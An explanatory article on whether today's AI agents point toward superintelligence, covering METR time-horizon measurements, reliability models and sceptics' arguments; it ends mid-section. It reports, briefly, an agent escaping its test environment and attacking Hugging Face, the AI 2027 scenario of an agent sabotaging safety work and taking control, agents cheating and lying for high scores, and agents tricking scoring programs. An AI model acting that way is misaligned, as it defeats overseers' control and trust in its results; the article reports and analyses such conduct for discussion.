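# Claims of superintelligence and the limitations of present-day AI agents

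## The claim that today's agents point to superintelligence

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Many researchers and technology executives believe that today's AI agents, programs that can carry out long computer tasks without a person directing each step, are early forms of it. Some expect superintelligence to take control of society. Critics respond that the agents are unreliable and uneven, and that their failures count against the prediction.

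The public has met the claim mostly through statements from the industry and from forecasters. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how bungling agents might give way to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In June of that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", and pointed to the arrival of agents able to do real cognitive work. He went further in July 2026, in an interview that appeared days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. (The singularity is the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes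 humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict.)

By November 2026, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) had reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected similar warnings but noted that most people in that community still thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

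### Terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that plans a step, acts through the tools available to it, observes the result, and repeats. The plans come from a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text. Ordinary software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model.

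Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its online shop charges some customers twice. The model first outputs a command to search the payment code. The harness runs the command and returns the matching lines. The model then writes a change to one of those lines and a command to run the shop's tests. Two tests fail, the harness returns the error messages, and the model writes a different change. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

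The loop lets an agent recover from a mistake, but it also lets an early mistake spoil everything that follows. This is why researchers are interested in reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs and under changed conditions, rather than whether it can succeed at all. An agent that repairs the shop's code on Monday but breaks it on Tuesday, given the same instructions, can do the job but not reliably. Brittleness is a narrower fault, in which a system fails because of a small change in the task or fails at a task easier than others it can do. For example, an agent is brittle if its repair goes wrong only because the request uses the word "clients" instead of "customers". Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models, along with fabricated answers and a tendency to lose track of long tasks.

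Superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* noted in November 2026. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. The US government has made the word more ambiguous, though its usage has no bearing on whether machines will surpass people. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now. The White House has since launched a "super intelligence" competition for children (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

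Superintelligence does not by definition include dominance, a state in which AI systems, not people, decide the main course of society. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had something like dominance in mind when he wrote in November 2026 that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Altman expects superintelligence but hopes to avoid dominance by making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In his essay, he describes people in the 2030s still loving their families and swimming in lakes.

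### Where the idea comes from

The core argument dates to 1965, when the statistician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design a better one, which would design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates the idea with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind. It learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times, and within days it could beat earlier versions that had already beaten the best humans. The example makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because research projects often lack the definite winner that a game of Go has.

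Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous website, lists that forecast alongside Herbert Simon's, also from 1965, that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Both men got the date wrong, but that doesn't settle whether AI is heading toward what they predicted.

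Good had mentioned control only as a proviso that the machine be docile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it the centre of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. He added that the first such system might gain a large enough lead to shape the world according to its goals. Neither writer had a working system to cite as evidence. Agents now exist, and much of the present dispute is about how to interpret them.

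### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is the most detailed version of the claim. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its models for AI research. Its central measure is a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

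The authors did allow for friction. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model, equivalent in their estimate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, and the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples. Extra coding labour brings diminishing returns, and other parts of research, such as choosing and running experiments, hold the pace back. The milestones in the *AI 2027* timetable, on the branch where the company does not slow down, are these:

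| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

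In AI 2027, a company trains a model called Agent-4 by rewarding success at tasks, and rewarding honesty only where the company can check it. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging work on its own safety, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. In the "race" ending, Agent-5 wins control through office politics, good advice and lobbying, all done better than any human could, rather than through a coup or mind control. By mid-2028, officials still sign off on high-level decisions but almost always accept what Agent-5 recommends. In a second ending, the company slows down and humans remain in control.

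*AI 2027* never presented its scenario as a firm timetable. Its authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. They also thought the scenario's events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that detail makes a story more useful to argue with but less likely to come true as written. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group moved its date for superintelligence to 2034 at the end of 2025. In November 2026 the group moved its dates sharply earlier again.

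*AI 2027* begins with unreliable agents. In its scenario, the agents of mid-2025 botch simple errands. Even the 2026 model is like a scatterbrained employee who needs close management, and it cannot beat a video game it has not seen before. Because *AI 2027* predicted these failures, an unreliable agent in 2025 or 2026 is not evidence against it, though unreliability that lasted well beyond the scenario's dates would be.

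### The argument in five premises

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the position, which he calls the superintelligence perspective, into three claims. The first is imminent recursive self-improvement, meaning that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI and progress will speed up dramatically. The second is imminent superintelligence, which this process will quickly produce. The third is imminent transformation, with perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. By comparison, electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

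Williams's three claims stop short of dominance. The whole route, from today's agents to machines in charge, needs five premises.

1. Agents are improving on a steady trend. Williams cites the length of software task that the best systems can complete half the time, which has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and faster since 2024.
2. Their present limitations will be overcome. Wang argued in November 2026 that models no longer lack intelligence; what they lack is know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, according to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*.
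3. AI will speed up its own development. Altman called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement in 2025, and the evidence has grown since.
4. Some systems will act against human wishes. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that go after high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes produce more careful cheating.
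5. Far greater capability will bring control over society. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, reasons from competition: whoever relies more on such systems will beat whoever relies on them less, and in an open contest between people and the AI, the AI wins.

Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 33% chance. The conclusion is probably likelier than that, because it does not strictly require the third or fourth premise. If the third is false, a steady trend could still reach superintelligence, only later. If the fourth is false, people might hand over their decisions willingly, and the competition Mowshowitz describes would give them a motive. The argument is harder to make without the second and fifth. Someone could also accept all five and still have considerable doubt. Christiano puts the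 chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he hopes they will do better.

### Three kinds of scepticism

Sceptics disagree with one another about which premise is false.

Some critics hold that today's methods will never produce superintelligence. They describe language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together by statistical pattern, and they expect progress to stall soon. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction, though one can reject that scenario without believing machine superintelligence is impossible. The failed forecasts of the 1960s are a fair reason for caution, but flat denials have recently fared badly. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International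 Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years.

Others expect slower progress, and they have much better evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show that agents can handle only much shorter pieces of real work. He finds that the gap between forecast and reality is widening. *Mother Jones* adds that recent gains have depended on huge investments of money and computing power, which may not continue. Williams shares much of this scepticism, starting from the principle that a claim of the largest and fastest transformation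 in history needs extraordinary evidence. He also concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them dispute the speed and scale of change but not its direction.

The remaining group thinks AI will work but will not dominate. It includes enthusiasts such as Altman and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that they expect people and institutions to keep control. The two sides agree on most of the facts of the attack on Hugging Face, but they differ over how reassuring it is that the attack lacked some elements of a takeover attempt. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agent had set no goals of its own. It was trying to finish a task that humans had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut it down. Christiano thinks the incident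 followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, mainly lacking the ambition to take over and the step of treating humans as obstacles.

### Two hasty inferences

Each camp tends to make its own kind of error. Sceptics tend to infer a permanent limit from a present failure. Mowshowitz describes people who dismiss AI because it once sent them to a closed shop or recommended the wrong number of pizzas, and who keep citing studies of models that have since been replaced. A failure is evidence of a permanent limit only if there is some further reason to think it will last, such as that it has persisted through several generations of models, or that someone can explain why more training would not remove it.

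One striking success doesn't show that AI is superior in general, though Wang's response to the Riemann proof comes close to assuming it does. He reasons that if AI can do perhaps the hardest thing people have ever attempted, it will probably outperform the best of them in nearly every field. There is some precedent for this, since models began to solve the hardest problems of an American school mathematics contest in December 2024 and became strong at programming and cybersecurity over the next two years. But work in those fields, like mathematics, is relatively easy to check. Reid and colleagues call software "somewhat the exception" because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, which also makes it easy to train on. They find that agents struggle most where checking is slow or impossible, as in legal work or long-range planning. A proof is about as easy to check as intellectual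 work gets, so the Riemann result is strong evidence about similar problems but much weaker evidence about a task like negotiating a merger, where nobody can check the answer.

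## The length of tasks agents can complete, and its extrapolation

The case that agents are improving on a steady trend rests largely on one graph, which the Berkeley non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has published since March 2025. It plots AI models by release date and time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at a 12-hour task, it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

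METR devised the measure because ordinary benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the maximum. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the best model scored 43.9% in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, which is about as high as a model can legitimately score, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers then move to a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with those on the old one. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both tests on a common scale.

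### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. Its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with a result that a program can score. One task is to speed up a tool for testing stock trades by rewriting part of it for a graphics chip, which takes a programmer about eight hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, and it asks them to work as fast as they can. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times.

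METR then runs an agent six times on each of the same tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) to the decline:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, the log-odds of success fall by the slope, β, each time the length doubles, whether from one minute to two or from one hour to two. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

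Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Twelve hours is 10.3 times as long as 70 minutes, or 3.36 doublings. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the slope is 1.386 ÷ 3.36, or about 0.412 per doubling of task length. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, with a logarithm of 4.595, so the task has to be 4.595 ÷ 0.412 ≈ 11.15 doublings shorter than 12 hours, or about 19 seconds long.

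| Success rate | Odds | Task length on the Opus 4.6 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 19 seconds |

The bottom of this table is calculated rather than measured. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The 99% figure is far beyond what the data can reliably estimate, and it is probably too low, because METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that much weaker models already succeeded almost 100% of the time on short tasks.

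The 50% success rate is also easy to misread, because it partly reflects luck from run to run and partly how well particular tasks of a given length suit the model. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's dashboard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

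### The trend

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other METR researchers, estimated that the best models of March 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, was about two seconds. The horizon had therefore doubled about ten and a half times in six years, or roughly once every seven months, and the researchers suspected that the pace had increased in 2024.

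In January 2026 METR re-estimated the trend with Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

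Some of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. But the doubling time gets shorter down both columns, so the new tasks can't fully explain the apparent speed-up.

The models then began to exceed what the test could measure reliably. METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

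To measure the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and its hardest tasks took people only about 30 hours. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee suspects that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it. Even in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

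METR published its next update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people much longer. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker where the work required judgment. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Even there, ratings had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year before to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

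### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another way to deal with worn-out tests is to combine many of them. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using an approach described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one capability number, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), the same S-shaped curve as METR's but without human completion times. Models that have taken two benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty, much as a teacher could work out which of two exams was harder from the students who sat both. The method doesn't assume any particular rate of progress, so a speed-up or slowdown can show up in the results.

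In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, though a point has no meaning in itself. GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched the record. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models on Epoch AI's everyday work, and both fell short of the standard the group sets for its own employees.

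To turn points into hours, forecasters use a rule of thumb. Among the models on METR's graph, as Naam explains, about five ECI points went with each doubling of the 80% horizon. In symbols, a model with index score E has an estimated horizon of

H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5)

where H₀ and E₀ are the horizon and score of a model that METR has tested. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so a model ten points above it would get 16 hours. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a similar estimate from Anthropic's internal index, and concluded that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

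The five-point rule can also be applied to the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, task length would double every 130 days at the first rate and every 111 days at the second. The first is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the rule was derived from models on METR's graph. The index can keep rising after METR runs out of hard tasks, but converting it to hours then assumes that the old relationship still holds at scores where nobody has checked it.

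### Extrapolating to weeks, months and years

The extrapolation counts the doublings needed to get from the present horizon to the target length, then multiplies them by the doubling time. A working month of 160 hours is 13.3 times Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, or 3.74 doublings. At 196 days per doubling, agents would reach it 732 days after February 2026. The table repeats the calculation for a 40-hour week and a 2,000-hour year, and all three use a 50% success rate.

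| Doubling time | Week-long tasks | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |

Lee assumes that task length doubles every six or seven months and gets about the same dates as the top row. The original METR paper projected even slower progress, in which AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, but only if the paper's results carried over to real software work.

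The choice of doubling time matters most for the year-long tasks, where it moves the date by more than two years. The starting point matters too. If Opus 4.6's real horizon was 5 hours, the dates in the middle row all come about five months later, and if it was 66 hours, they come nearly eleven months earlier. Mythos Preview doesn't help to choose between the rows, because all three rates predict a horizon between 15 and 25 hours for a model appearing in the spring of 2026, and that range is well inside Mythos Preview's interval.

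All of these dates assume that the doubling continues at a constant rate. Marcus calls this the "trillion pound baby" fallacy, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't keep doing so until college. He expects that shortages of energy or chips, or problems that today's methods can't handle, will eventually slow AI down. No exponential trend lasts forever, but this doesn't show whether this one will end before or after agents can complete month-long tasks. METR found no sign of a slowdown in its data, and points out that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like an exponential. Tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

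The trend could also bend upward. A system able to do anything a person can do would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. *AI 2027* used a curve that does, on which agents would be handling tasks of several months by late 2026. When METR compared different curves in March 2025, a plain exponential fitted much better than one that reaches infinity. But forecasters have also been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR employee, describes forecasts for the whole of 2026 that already seemed much too conservative a month after she made them.

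The extrapolation also depends, less obviously, on each doubling being about as hard as the one before. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed the easy stretch roughly between GPT-4 in March 2023, at about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, at about 40, so progress in those years probably looks faster on the graph than it was. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months. The easy stretch doesn't account for this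 growth, all of which was on the harder part of the scale.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another, so there is no fact about whether general capability is growing exponentially. That is a good reason not to treat a doubling in the length of tasks agents can complete as a doubling in intelligence. But we can still ask when an agent will be able to finish a particular month-long project, and the answer doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability.

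### The 50% threshold

Mythos Preview's result caused widespread alarm online in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that most of the alarm came from ignoring the success rate. He accepted that the model had more or less exhausted METR's tasks at a 50% success rate, but said there was plenty of room left for improvement at 80% or 95%. He also said that a graph of 50% success could not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI.

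The length of tasks an agent can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. On the Opus 4.6 curve, requiring 95% instead of 50% cuts the horizon from 12 hours to about 5 minutes. How much this matters in practice depends on how easy the work is to check. A programmer who can test an agent's work in a minute can discard the failures and still save a lot of time, but a bank can't do this if its agent sends payments straight to customers.

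METR replies that the 80% horizon is lower but has grown at a very similar rate, and it expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend. If so, Marcus's objection makes the predicted dates later but doesn't change the trend. The expectation is reasonable, but METR's data can't confirm it for 95% or 99% reliability. Mythos Preview has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% and four hours at 80%. The calculation that put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at 19 seconds would put Mythos Preview's at nearly ten minutes. METR added the two models to its graph eleven weeks apart. A thirtyfold improvement in that time is hard to believe, and more likely neither figure is very meaningful. A large gap between the thresholds is to be expected, if only because longer tasks offer more chances to make a fatal mistake.

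### Tidy tasks

Marcus also objects that the graph covers only software. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that Mythos Preview can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, and he doubts it could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. METR agrees with the general point. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

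The tasks are unusually neat, even for software work. METR scored them for messiness on a 16-point scale, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the longer tasks in the original study averaged 3.2, with none above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, including that agents never have to deal with other agents and that one mistake rarely ruins the whole task. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

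That goes too far, because agents in the original study improved at about the same rate on messier tasks, even though they did worse on them. This is some evidence that the trend extends beyond the tidiest work. But none of the study's tasks was very messy, and Witkin's objection is strongest for very messy tasks. Performance also dropped substantially when METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of only checking whether it passed automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks was 46% in October 2026, double the March figure but far below what METR's graph would suggest for tasks of that length.

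The recent speed-up may be limited to certain kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no speed-up on another test, in which models work without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data. This fits Marcus's view that much of the recent progress comes from combining models with code interpreters and other conventional software. It makes little difference to what agents can do today, but it is a reason to extrapolate more cautiously from the 89-day doubling time than from the older, slower one, especially outside programming.

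### Error bars and human times

The error bars on single models are huge, but those on the trend are much smaller because it draws on many models over several years. For models since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days. Even if the figure for Opus 4.6 is unreliable, we can be fairly confident that horizons on METR's tasks have been doubling in months, not years.

A more basic objection is to using human time at all. *The latest AI scaling graph*, which Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2025, praised METR's tasks but called the premise flawed. The time a person takes is an odd measure of how hard a problem is for a machine. One task, a payment-processing program, has a 3,000-word specification and takes an expert nearly 24 hours, some of which presumably goes on reading and typing, which take an AI very little time. METR has a good empirical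 answer, that human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, though Fithian's flat stretch shows that it predicts less well for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

Time horizons also depend on which humans are timed. Witkin calls METR's testers a small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. METR acknowledges that its testers start each task without context, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. An agent with an eight-hour horizon therefore may not be able to do work that takes an experienced employee eight hours.

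*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) estimates how much errors in the human times could matter. If METR's testers as a group were as unrepresentative as a typical individual, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling every human time would also double every horizon, leaving the growth from one model to the next unchanged.

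One possible bias wouldn't cancel out in this way. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best testers, who would have finished them faster than an average professional, making the tasks look too short. If so, the graph understates the horizons of recent models, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

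## Why agents fail and how reliability is measured

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right in a row (0.99^100), and less than a 1% chance of getting 500 right (0.99^500). This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them.

Neither assumption quite holds. An agent that has misread its instructions will probably make related mistakes throughout the task, so errors cluster in some runs while other runs have none. Repair makes a bigger difference. If the agent notices and undoes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to 90% for 100 steps and 61% for 500. To finish 500 steps 99% of the time, the agent would have to catch 99.8% of its mistakes.

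How easily an agent can recover from an error depends on the work. A coding agent can learn from a failed test that its change was wrong, and restore the old version of the file. An agent that has emailed the wrong price to a customer may never find out, and can't take the email back. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the seemingly simple things that leading systems struggled with, alongside counting the objects in an image.

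### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results roughly fitted a very simple rule. Each agent has a half-life, measured in human working time, and its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by that amount:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

As in METR's curve, t is the time the task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon. The model assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, so an agent ten hours into a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many smaller ones that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from earlier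 mistakes.

The model predicts the horizon at any other success rate. For 80% it is h × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's measurements have come out lower:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | 70 minutes |
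| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 5 hours 9 minutes | 4 hours |

The gap is small for two of these models and could be noise, but for Opus 4.6 the measured horizon is less than a third of the predicted one. Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible model, in which the risk of failure can change as a task goes on:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^κ)

When κ is 1, the risk of failure is constant, as in Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the risk falls the longer an agent goes without failing. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model tested, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate, as he explained in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

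For people, κ was about 0.37, which means their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would give them about a 6% chance of success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting mistakes, but Ord had pointed out that mixing people of different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each failed at a constant rate.

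Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on the results for agents. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is 2 hours 36 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, about a quarter as long. METR measured that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, yet in this example the agent's risk of failure doesn't fall as it works through any single task. The long tasks it completes come almost entirely from the easy half.

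Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of success against task length can't separate these explanations, however accurate it is. Repeated runs of an agent on the same task provide more evidence. Zhao notes that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Results would vary more between runs if failure were mostly bad luck. Under Ord's original model, which treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, tasks would have to be four times shorter for an agent to succeed in four out of four runs as often as it now succeeds in a single run. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, they had to be only about 2.4 times shorter.

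These figures, like GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many two-hour tasks, suggest that much of the mismatch comes from differences between tasks. A user who learns which tasks an agent nearly always completes can get much better results than the average suggests.

Zhao found no evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, he found some evidence that the risk rises, though this finding depends on assumptions that the data can't verify. The risk would rise if errors compounded, but the same pattern could also appear if difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

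Hamilton's curve and METR's logistic curve fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. The choice between them matters most at very high success rates, where METR has too little data to show which fits better.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

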